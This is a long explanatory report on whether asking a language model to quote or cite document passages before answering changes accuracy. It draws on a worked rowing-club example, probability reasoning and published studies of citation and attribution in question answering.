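# Asking a language model to cite passages before it answers: the effect on accuracy

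## What it means to ask for evidence before an answer

Evidence-first prompting means instructing a language model to quote or number the relevant passages of a document before it writes its answer. A language model is a program that continues text, and the prompt is the text someone gives it to continue. Here the prompt contains a document, a question about the document, and some instructions. The usual baseline is answer-only prompting, in which the user asks only for the answer.

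People give two reasons for asking for evidence. A reader can check the answer against the passages, and the answer may be right more often. These are separate claims, because a reply can be easy to check and still be wrong.

### One notice, four procedures

Suppose a rowing club pins up this notice:

> Line 1: The Heron, a two-person boat, is in the north shed.
> Line 2: Members can book boats in the north shed up to seven days ahead.
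> Line 3: Members can book boats in the south shed only on the day itself.
> Line 4: The clubhouse closes at eight in the evening.
> Line 5: Update, 1 March: the Heron is now in the south shed.

In April a member gives the notice to a model and asks how far ahead members can book the Heron. The right answer, "only on the day itself", follows from lines 5 and 3 together. Line 1 is out of date, and combining it with line 2 gives the wrong answer, seven days.

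| Procedure | Instruction that follows the notice and the question | A plausible reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer-only | Give only the answer. | Only on the day itself. |
| Evidence-first | First quote the lines that bear on the question. Then answer it. | "Update, 1 March: the Heron is now in the south shed." "Members can book boats in the south shed only on the day itself." Answer: only on the day itself. |
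| Inline citation | Answer, and give a line number after each statement. | The Heron is now in the south shed (line 5). Members can book boats there only on the day itself (line 3). |
| Post-hoc citation | Give only the answer. In a second request: which lines support this answer? | Only on the day itself. To the second request: lines 3 and 5. |

All of these replies are right, but they differ in whether and when the source reference appears. With evidence-first prompting, the model gives the quotes before it starts the answer. An inline citation is a source reference inside the answer, usually just after the statement it supports. A post-hoc citation is added after the answer is complete, either by the same model or by a separate search program. A single reply that gives the answer and then a list of lines is also post-hoc, since the model finishes the answer before it starts the list. Attribution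 is the general word for linking a statement to a source that supports it, and it covers all three ways of citing.

Extract-then-answer splits the work into two calls, which are separate requests to the model, each with its own prompt. In the first call, the model gets the whole notice and the question, and copies out the relevant lines. In the second, it gets only the question and those lines. Google's *Prompt design strategies* describes the general technique as chaining prompts, with the output of one step becoming the input of the next. In the Heron example, if the first call returns only lines 1 and 2, the model can't recover line 5 in the second. In a single evidence-first reply, the model still has the full notice while it writes the answer, so it can in principle recover from a bad choice of quotes.

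All of these procedures can run zero-shot, meaning with instructions alone, no worked examples in the prompt and no extra training. Google recommends always including a few examples, but someone with one document and one question rarely has any, so the zero-shot case matters most for ordinary use.

### Why the order can matter at all

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a chunk of about four characters. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. In Google's example, after "The dog jumped over the", "fence" has a probability of 0.77 and "ledge" 0.12. The system picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats, so the model's earlier words become part of the input for its later words.

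This makes the difference between the procedures easy to write down. Let *d* be the document, *q* the question, *e* the evidence and *a* the answer. The probability of a whole reply is then a product of two factors:

- Evidence-first: P(*e* | *d*, *q*) × P(*a* | *d*, *q*, *e*)
- Post-hoc citation: P(*a* | *d*, *q*) × P(*e* | *d*, *q*, *a*)
- Extract-then-answer: P(*e* | *d*, *q*) × P(*a* | *q*, *e*)

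With post-hoc citation in a separate request, the factor for the answer does not contain *e*. It is the same factor as under answer-only prompting, so the citations cannot make the answer better or worse. If one prompt requests both the answer and the citations, the answer can change because the instructions differ from the answer-only ones. With evidence-first prompting, the answer depends on *e*, so the quotes can change the answer, but whether they improve it has to be tested.

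Many newer models write out reasoning before their visible reply. OpenAI says its reasoning models generate an internal chain of thought to analyse the prompt. According to Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, Gemini 3 models reason by default before they respond, and developers can limit how deep the reasoning goes. Developers cannot switch thinking off on the newest Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, although most of these models still respond directly to easy queries. A model that reasons first can pick out lines 3 and 5 in its reasoning even when the user has asked for the answer alone, so answer-only prompting guarantees only that no evidence appears in the visible reply. A gain measured on a model without such reasoning may therefore shrink or vanish on a model that has it.

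### Long documents, searches and questions with two steps

The advice to quote first is mostly for long inputs. The context window limits how long an input can be. It is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it is a million tokens of input, or roughly 600,000 to 800,000 words.

When a collection is too big for the model's context window, or too expensive to send each time, developers use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches the collection for passages and gives them to the model with the question. In a typical set-up, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, cut 609 news articles into 6,296 chunks of 256 tokens, ranked the chunks by their similarity to the question, and passed the top ones to the model. Like evidence-first prompting, RAG selects passages, but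 a search program selects them before the model sees anything. The two can be combined, in which case the model chooses among the passages that the search returned.

The Heron question is a multi-hop question, which means that answering it requires combining two or more separate facts. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) gives a business example: what are the specifications of the server used in Project X? One fact identifies the server and another gives its specifications, and the two may well be in different files. Similarity search handles such questions badly, and a model cannot quote a passage that the search missed. Banerjee and colleagues found that the ten top-ranked chunks contained at least one of the needed facts for 82% of their questions, but all of the needed facts for only 19%.

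Sometimes there is no passage to cite for one of the steps in an inference. In another of their tests, the question is which character cannot eat brandade, and the text says only that a man called Stuart has been vegan for years. The model has to know already that brandade contains fish, so even the best possible citation supports only half of the inference.

### What can serve as evidence

A verbatim quote copies the words of the document. It uses extra tokens, but a reader or a simple text search can confirm that the words are in the document.

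A passage number is much shorter than a quotation, but somebody has to number the document first, and a bare "5, 3" puts none of the passage's wording next to the answer. The size of the numbered unit also matters. In its guide to citation formatting, OpenAI recommends blocks such as paragraphs as the default, because whole documents are imprecise and line ranges are harder for the model. Anthropic's citation feature for developers splits the text of PDF files into sentences, and developers can supply their own chunks if they want another size.

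The model can also paraphrase, for example by writing "The Heron has moved to the shed with same-day booking." This combines two lines into one, but a text search can't verify it, and the model has done most of the reasoning by the time it has written the sentence. A prompt that accepts paraphrases is closer to asking for an explanation than to asking for quotes, so its results are weaker evidence about the effect of quoting.

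### Right answer, good citations, honest citations

Researchers in this field often use three outcome measures, and a reply can do well on any two of them while failing the third.

Answer accuracy is how often the answer is right, regardless of its citations. Suppose the model replies that the Heron is in the north shed (line 1) and that members can book boats there up to seven days ahead (line 2). Both lines are relevant and support the statements they are cited for, and we can suppose that the model based its answer on them. The answer is still wrong, because line 5 overrides line 1.

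Citation quality has two parts. Recall is how fully the cited passages support the statements, and precision is how few of the citations are irrelevant. The reply "Only on the day itself (line 3)" is right, and the model did use line 3. But recall is incomplete because line 3 doesn't mention the Heron, so a reader who looks it up cannot confirm the answer.

Citation faithfulness means that the model used the cited passage to produce its answer, rather than attaching the passage to an answer it reached another way. Suppose the model now replies "Only on the day itself (lines 3 and 5)", which is correct and fully cited. It could still have answered from a general impression, picked up in training, that small clubs take same-day bookings, and then found two lines that fit. A faithful reply would have the same text, so a tester couldn't tell them apart by reading. The tester would have to change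 the source, for example by changing line 3 to "up to two days ahead", and check whether the answer changes with it.

Banerjee and colleagues score the answer and the evidence separately, then count how often both are right in the same reply. On 50 questions about long sets of news articles, OpenAI's GPT-5 model gave the right answer 86% of the time, but it both answered correctly and cited every required line only 28% of the time. This joint score combines accuracy with citation quality. It does not measure faithfulness, because a model can choose its answer first and then find a full set of correct lines to attach.

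### Five changes in one prompt

A request for evidence rarely comes alone. The two main prompts that Banerjee and colleagues compare show the usual bundle:

| What changes | Answer-only prompt | Evidence prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selecting passages | No request | Cite all lines the answer is based on |
| Order | Nothing precedes the answer | Line numbers come before the answer in the sample output |
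| Grounding restriction | Use the text; "strong, logical inferences" are welcome | Answer "entirely from the context" |
| Permission to say "not answerable" | None | Write "NA" if the context has no answer |
| Output format | A short answer in plain text | A structured record (JSON) with two fields |

A grounding restriction is an instruction to answer only from the supplied text. It often accompanies a request for evidence, but either can occur without the other, and the restriction has its own effects. In its guide for Gemini 3, Google Cloud warns that a blanket "do not infer" can cause the model to fail at basic logic or at combining information from different parts of a document. For example, no line of the notice states when members can book the Heron, so a model that reports only explicit statements can't answer the Heron question. The problem is worse for the brandade question, where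 a model that took "only from the context" literally would have to answer "NA" because the fish isn't in the text.

Permission to abstain also affects scores by itself. In a test on research papers, 12 of the 50 questions that Banerjee and colleagues put to the commercial models had no answer in the text. Models that received only retrieved passages declined to answer 24 to 40% of the answerable questions, often because the search had missed the relevant paragraph. Declining also earned them credit on the unanswerable questions, so their overall scores looked similar to those of models that had read the full papers. Anthropic's older advice in *Long context window tips* ties abstaining to quoting by having Claude look for relevant quotes first and answer only if it finds some.

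A comparison that changes several of these things at once cannot show which one caused the result. If each ingredient is either on or off, and order matters only when there is evidence to put in order, there are 24 possible prompts, and an experiment with two prompts tests only two of them. If accuracy rises by ten points, the cause could be the quotes, the order, the restriction, or several effects that partly cancel.

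Banerjee and colleagues used a cleaner design for their questions on news articles. Both prompts had the same instructions and the same output template, apart from the field for citations, so a difference in accuracy between them can be attributed to the request for citations. We still can't tell from this comparison whether the citations have to come before the answer. Testing that would take a third prompt that asks for the answer first and the citations second.

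### What developers advise

Of the three largest American developers, only Anthropic currently tells users to quote first. None of the guides shows a date, but Anthropic's covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2. For long document tasks, Anthropic recommends asking Claude to quote the relevant parts before it does the task, to help it focus on them and ignore the rest. The sample prompt has the model collect quotes from a patient's records and then use them to list whatever would help a doctor with the diagnosis. The guide gives no figures for this tip, which goes back at least to an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023). Neither OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* nor the company's general prompting guide contains such advice, and its citation guide puts references after the sentence they support, so that readers can verify it. Google Cloud's Gemini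 3 guide doesn't recommend quoting first either. It suggests declaring the supplied text the only source of truth when the model must not draw on outside knowledge, and putting the question after the data. The closest it comes to quoting first is a two-step instruction to verify that the needed information exists and only then to answer. That guide may no longer be Google's current advice, since Google released Gemini 4 Argon, with separate guidance, on October 13, 2026.

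## How the practice relates to research on answers with sources

Research on answers that come with sources is older than the advice to quote first. Researchers mostly wanted people to be able to check what a model wrote, but some also hoped for more accurate answers, and several measured accuracy. The work therefore bears only indirectly on evidence-first prompting. Most of the models date from 2021 to 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, so their scores are out of date, but it is still useful to compare how accuracy changed with how well the sources supported the answers.

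### Quotes before the answer, quotes after it

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 (trained it further) to research questions in a text-only web browser and collect quotes before answering. At each step the model issues a command, such as a search, a click or a scroll. One command copies an extract from the current page, and the system stores it with the page's title and domain. When browsing ends, the model writes its answer from a prompt that contains the question and the stored quotes but not the pages themselves. WebGPT is therefore a trained form of extract-then-answer.

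The quotes were meant to help people judge the answers. Paid contractors compared pairs of answers, and they did not have to research the facts themselves, only decide whether each claim was common knowledge or had a reliable reference. Nakano and colleagues used the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people will prefer. The best version of WebGPT writes 64 answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest. On questions from ELI5, a dataset drawn from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, judges preferred its answers to those written by people using the same browser 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. These preferences reflect coherence and usefulness as well as accuracy, so neither figure measures how often WebGPT was right.

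In a smaller test on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 58.7% of questions correctly by itself and 69.5% when it also had WebGPT's output. But that output relied on web search and on training with examples of people browsing, as well as on quotes. Nakano and colleagues had no version that searched without quoting, so we can't tell how much of the 10.8-point gain, if any, came from the quotes.

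Unlike the practice this report covers, DeepMind's GopherCite answers before it cites. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher to read Google Search results and write a single string containing an answer, a document's title and a verbatim quote from that document, in that order. While the model is quoting, the software permits only tokens that continue an exact copy of the source. Because the quote comes after the answer, it can't influence the answer's wording. It can influence which answer the user sees, because the system generates up to 64 candidates and a reward model picks one based on both the answer and the quote.

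Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quote supported it. GopherCite's best versions met both criteria for 80% of questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and for 67% of questions from ELI5. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, later pointed out that the 80% figure is hard to interpret because raters could skip questions, and only 115 of the 307 questions had ratings for every system.

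Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, where an answer can be supported by a quote and still be false. Raters who saw the quotes judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers both supported and plausible. In a separate evaluation, raters saw the same answers without the quotes, next to reference answers, and judged only 22.2% both truthful and informative. Gopher without search or quotes scored 21.2% on the same measure. GopherCite's answers were truthful less often than Gopher's (22.4% against 31.0%), but they were informative more often, and the test counts evasive replies as truthful.

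When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues think the format contributes to such errors. The search is unlikely to find a page stating that Red Bull does not give people wings, so the model has nothing to quote for a true answer but can quote the slogan to support the false one. Requiring evidence can lower accuracy in this way, and the same problem would apply to any system that rewards answers for having a quote.

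WebGPT did much better than GopherCite on TruthfulQA, with 54% of its answers both true and informative. The order of quote and answer may not explain the gap, because the two systems also had different base models, search engines and training. WebGPT's contractors also rated how trustworthy the sources were, whereas GopherCite's designers did nothing about unreliable ones. WebGPT still made the same kind of mistake. When asked whether making a wish brings success, it used an unreliable source and answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues warned that their training rewards a model for picking references that judges find convincing, even when those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

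### A standard that leaves truth out

By the end of 2021, researchers at Google had a formal standard for support. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, called it "attributable to identified sources", or AIS, and tried it out on conversational question answering, summaries and descriptions of tables. It is a measure rather than a system, so it has no headline score of its own. In the version that Bohnet and colleagues used, a rater sees a question, an answer and a source, and answers two questions:

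1. Can you interpret all of the information in the answer?
2. Does the source fully support all of it?

An answer is attributable if the response to both questions is yes. Neither question covers whether the answer is true. This is intentional, because truth is hard to judge for all but the simplest claims. The wrong reply about the Heron, which cited lines 1 and 2 of the rowing club's notice, would therefore count as attributable.

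Bohnet and colleagues built a task around the standard. A system receives a question and returns a short answer and a citation to one Wikipedia paragraph. Its score is the share of test questions for which most of five raters judge the answer attributable to the cited paragraph. They also recorded exact match, the share of answers whose text matches a reference answer, regardless of the citation.

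The two scores ranked the systems differently. A system that retrieved passages and answered from the top-ranked one gave attributable answers 65.5% of the time, the best result before any extra selection, but matched the reference only 41.1% of the time. Google's PaLM model answered from memory, with a paragraph found afterwards. Its answers were attributable 55.6% of the time and matched the reference 49.5% of the time. When the retrieval system read fifty passages instead of one, its exact-match rate rose to 53.3% and its attribution rate fell to 63.3%. Across all the systems in the study, the correlation between attribution and exact match was a modest 0.45.

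Exact-match scoring causes some of this gap. Bohnet and colleagues checked the disagreements by hand and found outdated reference answers, questions with several valid answers, and correct answers worded differently from the reference. Even so, a system's attribution score did not predict its accuracy well.

### Does choosing the best-supported answer help?

If support and accuracy were closely correlated, a system could be right more often by generating several candidate answers and keeping the one its sources support best. Two early studies seem to disagree about whether this works.

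One of them introduced ALCE, a benchmark (a standard test set with fixed scoring) for inline citation. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, gave a model passages of 100 words that a search had found and told it to cite them after each statement. The prompt included two worked examples, so this was not zero-shot. They scored three sets of questions:

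- ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, and accuracy is the share of the acceptable short answers that appear in the reply.
- QAMPARI has questions whose answer is a list, and five correct items earn full marks.
- ELI5 needs explanations, and accuracy is the share of three claims from a reference answer that the reply also makes.

A classifier checked whether the cited passages implied each statement. The best-known result is that, on ELI5, the cited passages did not fully support about half of the replies from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

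Gao and colleagues tested selection by having ChatGPT write four answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest citation recall. Bohnet and colleagues used a similar classifier to choose among the fifty retrieved passages rather than among answers. The table shows the percentages before and after selection.

| Study and system | Candidates | Accuracy | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
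| Bohnet and colleagues, retrieve then answer | 50 passages | 41.1 → 53.3 | 65.5 → 71.4 |
| Bohnet and colleagues, answer then retrieve | 50 passages | 49.5 → 49.5 | 55.6 → 59.0 |
| Gao and colleagues, ASQA | 4 answers | 40.4 → 40.2 | 73.6 → 84.8 |
| Gao and colleagues, QAMPARI | 4 answers | 20.8 → 22.8 | 20.5 → 21.2 |
| Gao and colleagues, ELI5 | 4 answers | 12.0 → 11.4 | 51.1 → 69.3 |

The 12-point rise in the first row, to 53.3%, may not be due to selection by support. The same kind of system also scored 53.3% when it read all fifty passages without that selection, so the rise may only show that an answer shouldn't depend on one passage that a search program ranked first. When PaLM had already answered, choosing a better passage couldn't change the answer, so accuracy stayed the same.

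I therefore don't see much disagreement here, since only Gao and colleagues chose among finished answers. Doing so improved support and left accuracy roughly the same. The gain in support is partly an artefact, because the same classifier chose and scored the answers, but human raters confirmed a smaller gain, from 74.7% to 79.3% on ASQA and from 50.8% to 59.7% on ELI5.

Accuracy might stay the same because all four answers draw on the same passages, and an answer that sticks closely to an unhelpful passage is still well supported. Gao and colleagues tested an extreme case by using the first two sentences of the top passage as the answer. Its citation scores were almost perfect, but its accuracy was low because it left out most of what the question asked for.

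### What else ALCE shows about accuracy

Gao and colleagues also had ChatGPT answer without any passages. It scored higher on ELI5 (18.6% against 12.0%) and QAMPARI (32.9% against 20.8%) than when it saw five passages and cited them, but slightly lower on ASQA (38.3% against 40.4%). They read the outputs and found that irrelevant passages had distracted the model. Citations that a search program added afterwards had a recall of 26.7% on ASQA, against 73.6% for citations the model wrote with its answer.

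Every system that saw passages in the main comparisons also had to cite them, so the lower accuracy could come entirely from the passages and not from the request for citations. Separating the two effects would require testing a model that sees the same passages but isn't told to cite them.

In another variant, which resembles extract-then-answer, ChatGPT first dropped the retrieved passages it classed as irrelevant and copied short snippets from the rest. It then answered from the snippets of ten passages instead of the full text of five. Accuracy rose from 40.4% to 41.4% on ASQA, by 3.7 points on QAMPARI and by 2.3 points on ELI5. Citation recall on ASQA fell from 73.6% to 65.3%, because a snippet can omit words needed to confirm a statement.

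The gain could also be explained by the model having material from twice as many passages. On ASQA, however, a version of ChatGPT with a longer context window scored about the same when given more full-text passages (36.1% with five, 36.7% with ten and 36.1% with twenty). This makes it a little more plausible that picking out the relevant parts contributed to the gain, but the evidence is weak because the model version was different and the gain on ASQA was small.

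### Reciting a passage from memory

When there is no document to quote, a model can recite a relevant passage from memory and then answer from it. *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tests this method. The paper's example is a question asking for the tenth decimal of π. Hardly any text states that the tenth decimal is 5, but many texts list the first digits. It may therefore be easier for a model that has learnt to continue ordinary text to write out the digits and then read off the tenth.

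The procedure has three steps. The prompt first shows a few questions with matching passages, and the model generates a passage for the new question. It then answers with that passage in the prompt. Finally, the system repeats this twenty times with different recitations and takes the most common answer. For one attempt, the probability is

P(*e* | *q*) × P(*a* | *q*, *e*)

which is extract-then-answer with the document removed.

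Accuracy rose for all four models on Natural Questions. With five examples in the prompt, PaLM went from 25.8% to 28.7% and OpenAI's Codex from 31.5% to 35.8%. But the recitation results came from a vote over twenty attempts, while the baseline was one direct answer, and voting can raise accuracy without any recitation. The comparison on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, is fairer because Sun and colleagues also took a vote over twenty attempts at chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out its steps before the answer.

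| Model, exact match on HotpotQA | One direct answer | Reasoning, 20 votes | Recitation, 20 votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM (62 billion parameters) | 20.5% | 23.7% | 26.5% |
| UL2 (20 billion) | 17.0% | 17.7% | 19.0% |
| OPT (30 billion) | 16.7% | 16.9% | 17.8% |

Recitation scores 0.9 to 2.7 points higher than reasoning with the same number of votes. So writing out relevant text before the answer probably helped these models somewhat, even though they had already stored everything in that text.

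A recited passage is not independent evidence, however, because the same model produces both the passage and the answer. If the model learned something false in training, the passage is likely to repeat it and the answer is likely to agree, so their agreement shows only that the model is consistent. Recitation can therefore make an answer more accurate without making it any easier to check. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reinforce the model's existing biases more than retrieval would, because every intermediate step comes from the model.

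"Recitation-Augmented Language Models" shows how much accuracy depends on the passage. On Natural Questions, UL2 scored 10.2% with no passage, 14.2% when it first recited passages from memory, and 41.0% when given the correct Wikipedia passage. On TriviaQA, UL2 answered correctly in about 81% of the attempts whose recitation contained the right answer, and in about 21% of the others. The wording of the correct answers in that second group can't have come from the recitation, so a model can write out a passage and still get its answer elsewhere.

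### Asking for Wikipedia's words

"According to" prompting is simpler and needs no worked examples. Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, added a line to the question that asked the model to rely on Wikipedia, without giving it any Wikipedia text. They measured quoting with a score called QUIP, the share of all 25-character sequences in the output that occur word for word in Wikipedia:

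QUIP = (number of sequences found in Wikipedia) ÷ (number of sequences in the output)

Here are ChatGPT's results for two of the added lines. The accuracy columns show exact-match scores, except for HotpotQA, where partly correct answers earn partial credit.

| Line added to the question | Quoting, Natural Questions | Accuracy, Natural Questions | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Accuracy, HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
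| None | 32.8 | 32.9 | 77.8 | 35.7 |
| Use only information attributable to Wikipedia | 37.0 | 33.9 | 76.6 | 36.2 |
| "Here's a direct quote:" (after a mention of Wikipedia results) | 33.8 | 27.6 | 70.1 | 33.1 |

The request for attributable information clearly increased quoting and hardly changed accuracy. The lead-in to a direct quote barely increased quoting, and it lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on TriviaQA and 5.3 on Natural Questions. Instructing ChatGPT to go to Wikipedia and find direct quotes also lowered accuracy on all three sets. With no document in the prompt, the model may not be able to supply direct quotes, so the losses don't carry over to quoting from a supplied text. The request for attributable information did raise the accuracy of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, by about a fifth of its baseline score on Natural Questions.

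On the short-answer questions the models answered first and explained second, so these gains didn't come from evidence that preceded the answer. Weller and colleagues measured quoting in the explanation, and they stress that this order differs from that of methods such as recitation. The added line is closer to a grounding restriction, except that the source is in the model's memory.

QUIP adds a check from outside the model, which recitation lacks, but it checks only whether the words appear in Wikipedia. In a hand-checked sample, 20% of the outputs with the lowest quoting scores contained made-up information, compared with 6% of those with the highest. High-scoring text can still give a wrong answer. When a smaller model was given the Wikipedia line and asked to complete Smokey Bear's slogan about what only you can do, it produced "Only you can remember". Its explanation shared more wording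 with Wikipedia than the one it gave without the line, but both answers were wrong.

*Verifiable by Design* (2024) describes a way to train a model to quote directly. The method samples several responses to a prompt, pairs one that has a high QUIP score with a lower-scoring one of similar length, and fine-tunes the model to prefer the first, whether or not its answer is correct.

### Where evidence-first prompting fits among current methods

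Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) provide the broadest survey of the field in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*. They sorted 134 papers on what they call evidence-based text generation, which they define as work that aims to make a model's output traceable to evidence. They searched for papers in February 2025, so the shares below mostly describe the field as it was at the end of 2024.

Of the 126 approaches in Schreieder and colleagues' collection that use outside sources, 58% retrieve passages before the model writes, 18% look for sources afterwards, and 4% retrieve while the model is writing. The other 20% work with evidence that the user puts in the prompt, which they call in-context attribution. Pasting in a document and asking for quotes is an example of this. Only 13% of the papers aim to quote, while 62% use inline citations.

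Evidence that serves mainly as a step towards the answer is rarer still. In 91% of the studies, the citations are in the final response, for the reader. A few put them in an intermediate text that the model uses but the reader doesn't see. Evidence-first prompting can do either, depending on whether the application displays the quotes. Schreieder and colleagues also mention prompting strategies called chain-of-citation and chain-of-quote, which are meant to improve how models cite. They classify citations by the kind of source, the size of the cited unit, the style, the visibility and the number per claim, but not by whether the evidence comes before or after the answer.

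## Why finding evidence first could raise or lower accuracy

Evidence-first prompting splits one task into finding the relevant passages and using them to answer. Many researchers already divide long-document tasks this way, as Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) note in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. The split makes it possible to calculate when the extra step should help.

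### Finding, then using

Let *q* be the question, *d* the document, *a* the answer and *E* the set of passages that the model selects. The chance that an evidence-first reply ends in the answer *a* is

P(*a* | *q*, *d*) = Σ<sub>*E*</sub> P(*E* | *q*, *d*) × P(*a* | *q*, *d*, *E*)

P(*E* | *q*, *d*) is the chance that the model selects exactly the set *E*. P(*a* | *q*, *d*, *E*) is the chance that it then answers *a*, when its input contains the question, the whole document and the selected passages. The sum runs over every set the model could select. The rowing club's notice has five lines, so there are 32 possible sets, including the empty one. Eight of them contain both line 3 and line 5, the two lines needed to answer the question about the Heron correctly.

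In extract-then-answer, the second term becomes P(*a* | *q*, *E*) because the model no longer sees the document when it answers. With answer-only prompting, the model answers without first citing evidence, and its accuracy can differ from this sum. If the two were always equal, asking for evidence could never change accuracy.

### The break-even point

Call a selection complete if it contains every passage that the answer needs. Let *c* be the chance of a complete selection, *a*₁ the accuracy after a complete selection and *a*₀ the accuracy after an incomplete one. The sum then shrinks to two terms:

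accuracy = *c* × *a*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *a*₀

Let *b* be the accuracy of answer-only prompting. The evidence step helps if the expression above is greater than *b*. Subtracting *a*₀ from both sides gives *c* × (*a*₁ − *a*₀) > *b* − *a*₀. If complete selections lead to better answers than incomplete ones, we can divide by *a*₁ − *a*₀:

*c* > (*b* − *a*₀) ÷ (*a*₁ − *a*₀)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 80% of questions correctly without an evidence step and 92% after a complete selection. If the document is then removed, a model with an incomplete selection must guess or rely on memory, so let *a*₀, its accuracy in that case, be 30%. If the document stays in view, the model can still find what it left out, so let *a*₀ be 70%.

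| Invented example | Document removed | Document in view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain after a complete selection | 12 points | 12 points |
| Loss after an incomplete selection | 50 points | 10 points |
| *c* must exceed | 0.50 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.81 | 0.10 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 0.45 |

With the document removed, one bad selection cancels out about four good ones.

A complete selection is less likely when the question needs more passages. If the model finds each needed passage independently with probability 0.9, then *c* is 0.90 for one passage, 0.9² = 0.81 for two and 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 for three. With the same invented accuracies, the results are:

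| Passages needed | *c* | Accuracy, document removed | Accuracy, document in view | Answer-only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 85.8% | 89.8% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 80.2% | 87.8% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 75.2% | 86.0% | 80% |

So extract-then-answer could make the same model more accurate on simple questions, make no difference on questions that need two passages, and make it less accurate on questions that need three. Du and colleagues saw a similar drop in accuracy on an established long-document benchmark, where open models that failed to extract the evidence scored below their own baseline.

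With real questions, unlike in the example, the baseline probably also falls when a question needs more passages, and some passages are much harder to find than others. In one test by Banerjee and colleagues, the text stated both that a character was vegan and that brandade is made from fish. Across questions of this type, OpenAI's GPT-4o cited the fact about the character 71% of the time and the fact about the food only 21% of the time, whereas Gemini 3 Flash cited each more than 99% of the time. A model that learned in training that brandade contains fish doesn't need the second passage, so it may have the information even when it doesn't cite that passage.

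Measuring *a*₁ and *a*₀ from a model's citations is also hard. Working back from the percentages reported for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash in Banerjee and colleagues' test on news articles, the models cited every required line in 43 of 150 replies, and 32 of those 43 had the right answer (74%). Of the 107 replies with incomplete citations, 91 had the right answer (85%). The difference is probably because the fully cited questions were harder, or because the models used lines that they didn't list. A model's citations are therefore a poor guide to *c* when the document stays in view.

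### Moving the passage next to the answer

One possible benefit of quoting comes from the position of the text. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. One passage contained the answer, and the rest were those that a search program ranked most relevant among passages without it. They varied where the passage with the answer appeared in the input.

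Accuracy was highest when the right passage came at the beginning or the end, and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 88.3% when it saw only the right passage and 56.1% when it saw no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the right one in the worst position, it scored lower than it did with none.

Quoting a passage verbatim repeats its words at the end of the model's input, just before the answer. The 2023 models that Liu and colleagues tested did well with text near the end, so quoting might have helped them. Listing line numbers wouldn't have the same effect, because it doesn't repeat the words. But to quote a passage from the middle, a model must first find it there, which can also be hard. When Liu and colleagues tested this step alone, using long lists of random identifiers, several models did worst when the target was in the middle, though Claude 1.3 was almost perfect.

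Part of the cause may be how models represent position. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, link the weakness to a common encoding scheme in which a token's influence fades with distance. Another 2024 paper with the same main title reports that an older open model gave more attention to documents at the beginning and end of the input, whatever their order.

The U shape has since become less typical. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally did best with text near the end of the input, and often did better with text in the middle than at the beginning. In *DySCO* (2026), Ye, Zhang and colleagues considered the middle-position effect less pronounced in modern models. Any gain from moving text towards the end is therefore probably smaller than it would have been in 2023.

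### Attention heads that copy

Quoting can help only if finding a passage is in some sense easier than using it. Research on how language models work internally gives some reason to think it is. A model has many attention heads, small components that each spread a fixed amount of weight over the earlier tokens at each step. The weights determine how much information the head takes from each token.

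Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy text from the input. They hid an unrelated sentence in a long text and asked a question that the sentence answers. A head scores a point for a token if it puts its largest weight on that token in the hidden sentence while the model writes the same token. The head's retrieval score is

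retrieval score = (tokens of the hidden sentence that the head copies) ÷ (tokens in the hidden sentence)

If an attention head copies nine tokens of a ten-token sentence, its score is 0.9. Wu and colleagues ran about 600 such tests per model and classified heads with an average score of at least 0.1 as retrieval heads. About 3 to 6% of heads qualified.

Switching off these retrieval heads makes a model worse at using facts from its context. In one test, a hidden sentence said that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. With some retrieval heads off, the model mentioned the sandwich but left out the park. With all of them off, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge. Switching off the same number of random heads did much less damage. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) also found that switching off retrieval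 heads did more damage than switching off random ones on multi-hop questions.

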